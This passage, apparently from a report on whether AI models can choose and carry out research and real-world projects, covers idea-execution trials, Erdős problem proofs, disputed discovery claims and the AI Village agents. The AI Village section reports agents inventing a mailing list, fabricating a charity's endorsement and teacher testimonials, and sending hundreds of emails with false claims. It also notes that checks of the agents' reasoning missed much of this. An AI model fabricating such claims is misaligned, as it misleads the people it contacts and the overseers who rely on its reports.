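No program can check a research proposal in this way, so someone has to do the research. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues recruited 43 researchers to carry out proposals from their earlier blind study, in which reviewers had rated a model's ideas as more novel than human ones. Each researcher named some preferred topics and was randomly assigned a proposal on one of them. Nineteen got a proposal by a human and 24 got one by the model, and none knew which kind they had. They had three months to write the code, run the experiments and describe the results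 in a four-page paper.

The 43 researchers spent 103 hours on average, a little more on the human proposals than on the model's. They had not written the human proposals themselves, so those proposals didn't benefit from anything their writers had left out. A panel of 58 reviewers then scored the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

The table gives average scores out of 10 for the same ideas before and after the work. The "effectiveness" score was a forecast before the work and a judgement of the results afterwards.

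| | Human, before | Human, after | Model, before | Model, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The model's ideas lost between 1.05 and 1.98 points on the four measures, which were novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall score. The human ideas lost 0.63 points overall and kept almost the same scores on the other three. The difference between the two falls was statistically significant on all four measures. A stricter second panel would not explain the difference, since that panel scored both groups of ideas.

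The model's ideas clearly lost their lead once they were carried out, but it is less certain that the human ideas turned out better. When Si and colleagues counted each of the 181 reviews separately, the human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty. But reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence, and when the researchers instead averaged the scores for each project, none of the differences between human and model ideas after the work was significant. The 43 projects were too few to establish that the model's ideas had fallen behind.

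Chance may also have exaggerated the fall. The 24 model ideas in this trial started with an average expected effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the model's ideas in the blind study. The 19 human ideas started at 4.83, compared with 5.13 for all the human ideas. Ratings of single ideas are so unreliable that a second panel would probably have given scores closer to those wider averages even if nobody had carried the ideas out. This could account for up to about 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference in effectiveness, but not for the difference in novelty, where the starting scores were close to the wider averages.

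### What changed during the work

The researchers could change the details of the experiments but not the central method, and Si and colleagues reviewed the proposed changes. The researchers made an average of 2.9 changes to each human proposal and 3.1 to each of the model's. The human proposals were often less complete. Researchers had to fill in the details of prompts 13 times across 19 human proposals and 7 times across the model's 24.

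The model's proposals were less realistic about cost than the human ones. Six of them called for people to evaluate the results, and the researchers replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human proposals needed that change. One of the six planned to have native speakers of several languages judge a model's answers, which an early reviewer thought could be a major contribution. After the change, another reviewer complained that without human judges it was hard to tell whether the answers had improved.

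Leaving out those six ideas did not change the main result, though they were arguably not tested fairly. The instructions were to propose projects that could be completed within three months, and a plan that exceeds its budget is a worse plan. For example, if the charity's agent proposed to interview every older resident in the town, the worker would have to cut interviews, and the finished project would be weaker than the proposal.

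Scores probably fell mostly because the second panel could see whether each method had worked. The first reviewers had often assumed that it would, and some wrote that their score depended on it. One reviewer on the second panel noted that an elaborate method for making a model more empathetic was not markedly better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. The second panel also noticed missing comparisons and heavy computing requirements, which hardly anyone had mentioned when reading the proposals.

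The first scores correlated only weakly with the second on most measures, and for the model's ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. With 24 ideas, a negative correlation could easily be chance, but there is no sign that a director could have used the first scores to pick the projects that later did well.

The trial is the most direct evidence for the execution claim, but it covers only ideas about prompting and a model from 2024. Of the 66 people who joined, 23 did not finish, nearly all for personal reasons. One stopped because the proposal was so vague that carrying it out meant inventing the method. The rule against changing the central method makes the comparison fairer, but it also kept the researchers from improving weak ideas, as they normally would. Si and colleagues published five randomly chosen model projects in full, and two of them scored 5.0 and 4.8 overall,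 well above the human average of 3.97.

### Novices in a laboratory

The research projects needed only computers, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could guide people through physical work in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other half could use the internet but no language models. Both groups attempted five tasks in a laboratory without human guidance, in four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The people who assessed the results did not know who had used a model.

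The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). So few people finished that the study can't rule out a difference, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the other group's completion rate to 2.6 times that rate. But the models probably did not turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers, since about 95% of the people who had them did not finish.

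Other measures were more favourable. The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although no difference was statistically significant across all the participants. On the task with the clearest difference, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. Hong and colleagues also divided the work into 22 smaller stages, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the group with models had reached the stage.

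Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, and estimated that access to language models would multiply a beginner's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. The data most likely reflect a modest benefit, because results from the smaller stages also suggest one.

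Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. Those with access to models found them less useful in the eighth week than in the second, while those without access became more convinced that models would have helped them. A video can show how someone holds and moves a tool, which written instructions describe poorly. The preference for YouTube fits the suggestion that the training text leaves out practical know-how, although it could have other causes.

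The trial ended in August 2025, and newer models may give better guidance, particularly if they can watch the work through a camera. The beginners also had to know what to ask, and nobody experienced was there to notice when they misunderstood an answer. The charity's situation is easier in that respect because its worker already knows how to open a hall and talk to residents. The worker can also catch errors that the agent can't see, the kind of repair that raised the chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%.

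## Claimed discoveries and who chose the problem

Some companies now report finished discoveries by language models, and the best of these are strong evidence against the view that models only rearrange what is known. How much credit a model deserves depends on who chose the problem, how much of the answer others had already published, who did any physical work and who checked the result.

Solving a problem is also different from choosing one. Suppose the charity's director tells the agent that older residents keep missing hospital appointments and asks for a remedy. If the remedy works, the agent has solved a problem that someone else posed. If it decided to guarantee neighbours' lifts rather than hire a minibus, it also chose the method. But the director chose the project, and the agent would deserve credit for that choice only if it had noticed the missed appointments itself and judged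 them worth the charity's $5,000.

### Problems that Erdős left behind

Mathematics provides the clearest cases, because it needs no physical work and a computer can check a proof. Many involve the hundreds of unsolved problems left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester lists these problems on a website.

An early claim about these problems was wrong. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). In The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck explains that the models had mostly found existing solutions by searching the literature. The website had marked the problems as open because nobody had connected them with those solutions, so finding them was still useful.

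In September 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI published a much stricter test, *FrontierMath Erdős*, in which Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 conjectures that were still open as of August 2026. Bloom picked them from the 652 open problems on his website, choosing only those whose solution by a human would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Fixing the list in advance matters because companies announce their successes but rarely their failures. The mathematician Terence Tao has made the same complaint about most of the evidence on AI and mathematics.

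The models worked without human guidance or internet access, though they had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. They could prove or disprove each conjecture and had to write the argument in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. Each attempt had a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems within the budget, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, often with a larger budget, and it solved three others. The table covers all of Astra's attempts.

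| Problem | Question | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If every subset of n whole numbers has a different sum, how small can the largest number be? | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Can a network need infinitely many colours if two colours almost suffice for every finite part? | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | How many primes must divide the sums of pairs from n numbers? | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
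| 548 | How many connections force a network to contain every small tree? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | At which rates can a network grow while avoiding a given pattern? | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra failed on the other 63. Epoch completed 172 attempts on 56 of them, and none succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000.

### Are the solutions new?

Problem 1, which dates from 1931, is to find how small the largest of n positive whole numbers can be if every subset has a different sum. For four numbers, the powers of two 1, 2, 4 and 8 work, but so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller largest number. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had brought that fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes if n is large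 enough, although its proof doesn't establish how large n must be.

Nobody had published this answer. Both it and the answer to problem 74 contradict what Erdős expected. A model that only repeated the prevailing view would presumably have kept trying to prove both conjectures. But the task invited disproofs, so Astra didn't need to be unusually independent to look for one.

The proof for problem 548 is short enough to outline, and it shows how work can be both new and recombined. A graph is a network of points joined by lines, and a tree is a connected graph without loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that if the points of a graph have more than k − 2 neighbours on average, the graph contains every tree with k points. For example, an average above 2 guarantees both a chain of four points and a point joined to three others.

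Astra's proof puts the graph's n points in every possible order and, for each order, counts the neighbours of the first point. If the graph has m lines, the counts add up to 2m(n − 1)!, because each point comes first in (n − 1)! orders and the points have 2m neighbours between them. The central step proves by induction that if a particular tree with k points is missing from the graph, the same total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Therefore

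2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

Dividing both sides by n! gives 2m/n ≤ k − 2. Since 2m/n is the average number of neighbours, any graph with a higher average must contain the tree.

The proof uses counting over all orders and induction, both standard tools, so a critic could call it a recombination. But mathematicians had the same tools for over sixty years and proved only special cases. Bubeck says that the models are moving from recombining knowledge to producing new mathematics. The Decoder adds that it is still an open question whether scientific progress is ever more than clever recombination plus some reasoning.

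Adamczewski and Bloom caution that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed, and that experts need time to tell this apart from a significant idea. Bloom thinks many of the Erdős problems that AI solved earlier were obscure and that their solutions adapted well-known techniques in straightforward ways. He makes an exception for three famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. Quanta Magazine describes one AI solution from before August that used a branch of mathematics nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems, which is better evidence of a useful idea than the proof's correctness alone.

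Astra solved some problems more than once. On a first examination, Adamczewski and Bloom judged that its four proofs for problem 126 included three distinct arguments, and that its six disproofs for problem 74 also included three. The two disproofs for problem 1 were essentially the same. One model can therefore find several arguments for the same answer, even when a checker rejects every attempt that fails.

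### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean can check that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician has to check that the statement matches the original question. Problem 741, for example, concerns the "density" of a set, which has several possible definitions. An earlier proof-search agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and it remains open under a third. Adamczewski and Bloom reduced the risk of a mismatch by having Bloom select or review the formal statements for their test.

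Requiring formal proofs can also hide a model's ability. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) compares two versions of the unit distance result. The ordinary proof is 18 pages long, while a later Lean version is 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep theorem that the standard Lean library lacked. Some of the models that scored zero may have found a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

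Models get little credit in this test for deciding what to investigate. Erdős or his colleagues asked the questions, Bloom decided which ones mattered, and Astra chose only the methods. Adamczewski and Bloom say they measure the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who writes that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas (the intermediate results in a proof) is often much harder than proving them.

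Litt's remark also blurs the line between choosing a problem and solving one. A model that proves a difficult conjecture without help has to decide which intermediate results to try, so in a sense it does choose questions. But it can judge an intermediate result by whether it helps prove the conjecture. The charity's brief, "something useful for older residents", gives the agent no comparable way to decide whether missed appointments matter more than broken lamps.

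### The release of 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a far larger collection of results from an internal model. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. That is roughly one group for every eleven problems, although a group may contain partial progress and the figures are OpenAI's own. Nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. OpenAI estimates in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service.

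Publishing the number of attempted problems partly answers Tao's complaint. But International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI did not publish the prompts, so outsiders can't see how much help they contained. OpenAI also decided which results were significant enough to release. An independent group of mathematicians advised it on the release but did not endorse the findings.

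Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three within a day of releasing them. It also revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs or correct statements. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find further errors. The three withdrawals are only a lower limit on the number of faulty manuscripts, since a day is far too short to check all 722.

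Many of the proofs have Lean versions, which are much harder to doubt. Epoch's list is a useful check because Bloom had finalized it before the release. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, records that people or models had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them through OpenAI's release. Astra had solved five in Epoch's own attempts. Epoch counts solutions by anyone and doesn't know how many attempts they took, so the 17 is not a success rate. Still, a quarter of these difficult problems, all open in August, had solutions less than three months later.

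A correct proof may still be of little use to other mathematicians if they cannot follow and adapt it. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems, found it unintelligible, and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight into the bin. This is one reader's reaction to one paper. OpenAI has promised to improve the exposition in future releases.

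Credit is harder to assign when people and models work together. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges collaboration between mathematicians and AI models. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Unless someone establishes what information the model received, the result is weak evidence about how much of the idea was the model's own.

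OpenAI is clearer about its August results. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that OpenAI staff helped prepare the manuscripts and Lean proofs, while the model generated the mathematical arguments. Other models then solved at least one of the same problems in ordinary chat sessions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable both proved the existence of nonsofic groups, a question in algebra. He argues that the barrier is often just asking the right question. If so, people who direct models towards promising problems contribute a great deal, even when they write none of the proof.

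### Two disputes in biology

No program can check a biological hypothesis the way Lean checks a proof, so someone has to test it in the laboratory. In 2025, Google introduced its AI co-scientist, a system of agents that propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London gave it a question that they had already answered in unpublished work. The question was how one family of mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that move between bacteria, had spread to so many species. These elements make their own protein shells but need tails from viruses that infect bacteria. The researchers had found that the elements can use tails from different viruses, which lets them enter different species. The system ranked the same explanation first among its hypotheses.

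The dispute is about how large a step this was. *New Scientist* reported in 2025 that the system had received the team's 2023 paper, which showed that these elements take tails from viruses. When they wrote it, the researchers believed an element could use tails only from a virus in the same cell. Penadés told the magazine that all the pieces were already published and that the system had put them together.

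The published paper therefore supplied much of the hypothesis, but not all of it. The missing step can't have been entirely obvious, since the people who knew the subject best had assumed otherwise. The system may have reached the answer because it gave their assumption little weight, or because it missed the assumption altogether. One success isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and Google's system would have to answer many such questions before anyone could estimate how often it is correct. In this case, the system contributed a plausible explanation to test, while people chose the problem, did the experiments and checked the answer against results they already had.

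Anthropic's enzyme claim is also hard to assess because Claude may have had unpublished help. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, according to the *New York Times* article *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

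A search of published papers can't resolve this disagreement. If the group's account is right, the model could have got an idea from its users that no paper contains. To work out what Claude added, someone would need to compare the group's messages with the model's answers in the order they appeared. Until someone does, the claim is poor evidence that a model can choose or solve a biological problem without the specialists who brought it.

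### Research without a proof to find

Research is more open-ended when the question is fixed but nobody has specified what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 two research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

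People had again chosen the questions, and the work took place on computers. The agents had to choose a line of investigation and decide when they had learned something worth reporting, and they fell short of the authors' standard in these tasks. Two cases are too few to show how often agents fail, and the authors may have judged the agents partly by how closely they followed the approach the authors had in mind. Still, the contrast with mathematics is informative, because Lean would have accepted a strange but valid proof, whereas a researcher also has to persuade someone that a result answers the question.

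OpenAI's and Anthropic's own accounts suggest that people still make most of the larger choices. In September 2026, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It added that "people still set our research priorities". Anthropic reported in the same month that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

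Outsiders have not verified either statement, and both companies have reasons to appear both advanced and in control. The two statements are compatible, because a model can lead a project that someone else decided was worth doing. Neither company has published a comparison of projects a model chose freely with projects its researchers chose. The closest evidence is still the proposals in *IdeaTaste*, which covered far fewer tasks than human papers when agents knew only a field's name and definition.

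## Agents with an open goal and human helpers: the AI Village

The AI Village gives more direct evidence about choice, because its agents have repeatedly picked their own projects and have sometimes needed people to carry them out. AI Digest, a research group that tracks what AI systems can do, has run the Village since April 2025. Its staff give several language models a goal, such as raising money for charity, and anyone can watch the models pursue it for days or weeks.

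### How the Village works

Each agent is named after its model and has its own computer, internet access, a Google account and a place in a shared group chat. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that before each click or message, the model sees its instructions, its memory, recent chat messages, a record of its latest actions and a new screenshot.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so after about 40 actions the agent writes notes for itself and starts a new session with them. When the notes get too long, it shortens them. One agent lost track of its Twitter account this way and never posted again.

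Staff usually set a new goal each Monday and send one to four more messages during the week. In the first few months, viewers could also write in the chat, where they helped, distracted and occasionally trolled the agents. Staff closed the chat to viewers in 2025, which made it easier to tell which ideas were the agents' own. The Village began with four agents working two hours a day and had more than 15 working four hours a day by June 2026. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, by Kozobarich, an outside observer, gives a more recent figure of 27 agents working eight hours a day.

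### A story in a park

In spring 2025, after the agents had raised about $2,000 for charity, staff let them choose their next goal. AI Village's *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* describes what followed. The agents wanted to create an interactive story. Staff suggested that this was slightly underwhelming for a team of leading models, and the agents then combined it with a stranger's suggestion on Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. The agents came up with the story and decided to combine the two ideas, but they might never have planned an in-person event without the staff's remark and the stranger's suggestion.

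GPT-4.1 quickly wrote *Resonance*, a science fiction story with a branching plot, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 turned it into slides. The agents struggled to find a venue. OpenAI's o3 made up a budget and started looking for a hall. In 26 days the agents sent eight emails to venues, and one negotiation ended when they learned that the hall cost $7,500. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025) adds that they found a free library room, but it closed at 5.30 pm and they had planned to start at 7. Staff finally told them to pick a park, and o3 chose Dolores Park in San Francisco.

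o3 also told the others about a mailing list of 93 people, which had never existed. Claude Sonnet 3.7 responded by creating an empty file with the list's name, and all four agents spent four days trying to recover the missing contacts. People repeatedly told them that there was no list. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, puts the cost at more than eight hours of work. The agents had copied the claim into their memories, so each new session started with it as an established fact. Asking one another couldn't expose the mistake, because they had all got it from o3.

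Staff provided someone to stream the event and told the agents to find a person to run it. Claude Sonnet 3.7 asked for one on Twitter, and Larissa Schiavo volunteered. The organisers counted 23 people at the park on 18 June 2025. Schiavo read out the slides, the audience voted on how the story should continue, and Claude Opus 4 rewrote a slide that was missing text while everyone waited.

### An event with a budget and an organiser

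The next event was much closer to the charity's brief. On Monday 8 June 2026, staff asked GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 to organise any event that people could attend at a venue in San Francisco. They encouraged the agents to be ambitious and creative. The agents had $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time. She could object to their plans, but her job was to support their aims rather than her own.

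Most of the details come from AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026). The page reproduces the staff's message in full, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the account of the week, and a note warns of possible inaccuracies. AI Digest's list of posts, *Interactive AI explainers*, includes no separate account of the event. The chat messages Claude quotes are therefore better evidence than its narrative.

The agents settled on a concept almost at once. GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Claude Opus 4.8 proposed an "AI Village Showcase & Meetup". They had merged the two ideas before Schiavo said hello. Nothing in the account suggests that they considered a different kind of event. Schiavo then offered two venues, with room for about 150 and 300 people. The agents chose the smaller one, The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement. By mid-afternoon on the first day, they had a venue, a date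 and a sign-up page.

Much of the apparent progress since the 26 days of searching in 2025 may be due to Schiavo and the budget, because the earlier agents had no money and nobody to suggest venues.

The agents were productive at work they could do on a computer. GPT-5.5 wrote a schedule, food plans and instructions for volunteers, and Claude Opus 4.8 caught a wrong street number before it reached the flyers. Claude Fable 5 joined on the second day and tested the materials by imagining a guest called Sam, who was shy, not technical and unwilling to ask for help. It found an activity where Sam would get stuck and a sign with out-of-date times, and the agents fixed both. It also built the Artifact Wall, a projected page that showed guests' haikus and headlines as they came in.

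The Wall was Schiavo's idea. She also shopped, got the materials printed, and tested the projector, microphones and Wi-Fi at the venue. When the agents produced too many overlapping documents, she had them cut these to one, and she got them to reverse a rule against QR codes on printed material. She did much more than carry out instructions, so the event can't show what the agents would have managed with a less experienced helper.

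More than 70 people signed up and 15 came, or about one in five. People often sign up for events and then don't come, so the agents may not be to blame for the low turnout. Turnout figures for similar events in the city would help settle this.

The agents spoke to the guests through text-to-speech software. They had rehearsed one sequence without a mistake on the Thursday, while all four were active. On the night, Claude Opus 4.8 took 69 seconds to respond to its first cue because it was writing its memory notes. The agents then had to repeat their welcome because they had left out the speech command. Schiavo called Kimi K2.6 twice before it delivered its line, and in a later demonstration it didn't answer at all. By its own account, it too had been updating its memory.

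A guest called Toshi held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini 3.5 Flash identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 as cloth or a strap, and Claude Opus 4.8 as a blank white rectangle. An agent that makes such mistakes will also have trouble noticing that a room is half empty or that guests are bored, so it depends on someone to tell it.

Toshi also complained that the event felt like a generic "AI creativity lab". Claude Opus 4.8 replied that the agents had made safe choices because they couldn't see the room and were afraid of failing in front of people, and it asked for a sharper constraint. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Fear of a live failure might explain the paper backups, but the agents chose the theme within minutes, apparently before discussing what could go wrong. The request for a constraint has better support, since agents in *IdeaTaste*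 covered far more of a field when researchers assigned them topics.

One guest's complaint doesn't establish that the event was unoriginal, and a party hosted by language models is unusual. But the format is familiar, since many groups showcase their own work. Guests contributed 13 items to the Artifact Wall. One of them, from someone called Max, was a plan for a "Blue Brine Banquet", a dinner for Dead Sea oceanographers at a dim sum restaurant. This idea is more distinctive than the event the agents chose, although an agent may have helped Max with it.

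### What the agents choose when they are free

Staff have also given the agents several periods with no assigned goal. The table is based on three AI Digest sources: its timeline for 2025, *Each agent* (2025) for December, and *Pick your own goal* (2026) for February.

| Free period | What the agents worked on |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | A 160-sentence science fiction epic, then plans for the story event |
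| June 2025 | A fault in one agent's browser, a system of rotating leadership |
| July 2025 | Problems with their T-shirt shops, a cyberpunk role-playing game |
| Mid-August 2025 | A worldwide data collection project |
| Late August 2025 | The number puzzle *2048*, a newsletter about AI, lists of supposed software faults |
| October 2025 | Computer-generated art, news digests, software that fetches NASA's picture of the day |
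| December 2025 | More lists of faults, a method for managing memory, dashboards |
| February 2026 | An archive, a handbook, essays and a timeline, all about the Village |

The agents were willing to choose projects, and their choices varied, but most of the projects consisted of text or software, and many were about the agents themselves. In February 2026, staff had encouraged them to pick something "new and different". Their handbook on running the Village grew from 7 sections to more than 45 in one day. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 52 essays, mostly on the difficulties of agents working together. According to an essay from that week, agents habitually favour work that is finite, easy to read and part of an existing series. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a set of templates for community clean-ups, which was less focused on the agents themselves but built on the goal they had just finished.

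Letting the agents elect a leader to choose the week's goal made little difference. According to AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, the agents elected DeepSeek-V3.2, then built an interactive fiction game and started a knowledge base.

A partly open goal in June 2026 had similar results. Eleven agents had the goal "Surprise each other!" while the four agents in the other chat room planned the showcase. The eleven described one another as animals, wrote one another's memoirs and made a crossword about the Village. Claude Opus 4.6 also wrote eleven letters that nobody had ever sent, including one to DeepSeek-V3.2 from the error code that appeared after every command it ran. That letter seems to be more than a stock idea, although its subject is again the Village.

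The agents' most ambitious physical project came after staff gave them a way to ask people to do physical tasks and encouraged them to think of uses for it. According to Kozobarich, Claude Opus 4 proposed a worldwide artwork that would be visible from a satellite, and Gemini 2.5 Pro reduced this to a scavenger hunt. Within five minutes, the agents had added buried time capsules, environmental sensors, surveys of public infrastructure and a schedule that followed the sun through 24 time zones. They praised one another's additions as brilliant and named the result the Global Data Mosaic. It was clearly not a copy of an ordinary event, but each addition made it harder to carry out, and none of the agents cut it back to something a few helpers could finish. During the August holiday, they lost two full days because they couldn't share a working link to the submission form.

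The free periods offer some support for the choice claim. The two most ambitious attempts to bring people together in the physical world, the Global Data Mosaic and the story event, both followed a push from staff. But the agents' circumstances also steered them towards writing about themselves. Their memories were full of the Village, and most free periods lasted a week or less. In February, staff urged them not to "sleep, wait, or monitor", although a project that depends on other people involves a lot of waiting. By June 2026, they also needed permission to contact strangers. A fairer test would give an agent a fresh memory, a budget, a helper and several weeks, and would be repeated many times.

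One small experiment suggests that the group is only part of the reason the agents choose quickly. In August 2025, the agents competed to complete as many games as possible, and some switched games after hearing how others were doing. Tekofsky reports that when the organisers repeated the task without a shared chat, each agent stayed with the first game it chose.

### Cleaning a park through volunteers

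The agents have done better at physical work when someone else set the goal. In February 2026, staff asked them to adopt a park and get it cleaned (AI Digest, *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*). The agents searched public complaint records and chose Devoe Park in New York, which had 260 complaints about litter, and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco.

Nobody answered the agents' formal requests for helpers. Volunteers came through social media and the agents' articles, and one said an article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention. A volunteer called Alice promoted the project on Tumblr and put together a group of four. Two days before the Devoe Park clean-up, Gemini 3 Pro noticed that the agents' documents gave an address three miles from the park, and the agents corrected dozens of files. They postponed the San Francisco clean-up because the parks department wanted at least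 three weeks' notice.

Ten people signed up for Devoe Park, and on 14 February five people filled six 30-gallon bags with rubbish. Volunteers did much of the promotion and all of the cleaning, and five people could have organised the morning's cleanup themselves with far less paperwork. Still, the agents picked a park that needed cleaning and found people who cleaned it, so their plans can lead to finished physical work.

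### Invented endorsements

Someone who wasn't in the park would need evidence from the people who were, because the agents' own reports are often wrong. In October 2025, staff asked the agents to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool to help people find out which benefits they could claim, and several Claude models emailed charities about it. According to Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, only Heifer International replied, and both of its emails were rejections. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. Later emails described Heifer as using the tool and then as deploying it around the world. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the supposed validation in its memory, and it kept citing the validation.

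When the agents promoted a puzzle game the following month, they wrote testimonials from invented teachers who had supposedly used it in class. Over two weeks, the Claude models tried to send about 300 emails to charities and journalists, most of which contained false claims. The models had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails in these campaigns, all of them truthful.

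The organisers later reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent said it intended to make something up and then did so. Tekofsky had found no such statement behind the Claude models' emails, so checking an agent's reasoning for signs of deceit could miss false claims like those in the emails. Staff first told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails. They now approve a message to a stranger only if they expect it to be substantially valuable to the recipient.

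### Newer models and missing comparisons

The agents became more reliable during 2025. o3 had made up a budget and a phone, but Tekofsky reports no such fabrications by GPT-5.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro spent two weeks acting as if it were trapped when it was clicking in the wrong places, while Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks. Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude Sonnet 3.7, and it made 18 exhibits to Sonnet's 8 when the agents built a digital museum.

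These improvements in carrying out a goal don't show that the agents got better at choosing one. Tekofsky also observes that the late 2025 agents often became less effective after finishing the most obvious tasks. Kozobarich reports that in a more recent fundraiser for Doctors Without Borders, the agents put more effort into proving that donations were secure than into reaching donors, though rules against contacting strangers also limited them.

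Tekofsky calls the Village an "existence proof", meaning that it shows what agents can do but not how often they do it. The Village normally runs one copy of each model, with one set of memories, so an odd habit may come from the model or from something that happened to that copy. Agents also interfere with one another, as they did with the 93 contacts. In a few experiments, a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole group. The software may also hold some agents back, because it makes them use screens designed for people instead of giving them direct access to email and files. Binksmith reports one partial check, in which a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 ran on different general-purpose software for four months and seemed about equally competent.

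The Village also has no human control group. The organisers could give several teams of strangers the June 2026 message, the same $1,000 and a week of Schiavo's time, then record how soon each team settled on a concept and how many guests came. Some of those teams might well announce a showcase on the first morning.

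## Shops, cafés and marketplaces where agents direct people

The AI Village's events ended after a few hours, but a shop has to keep ordering stock, paying staff and attracting customers. Its sales also roughly measure demand for what it offers. Andon Labs, a start-up that tests agents by having them run businesses, has put language models in charge of vending machines, a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. The shop is the most relevant to the choice claim because its agent could decide what to do with the premises.

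### Vending machines, simulated and real

*Vending-Bench* (2025) introduced a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine. Each task is simple, but the models often performed worse as the simulation went on, much like the models that lost track of long sums.

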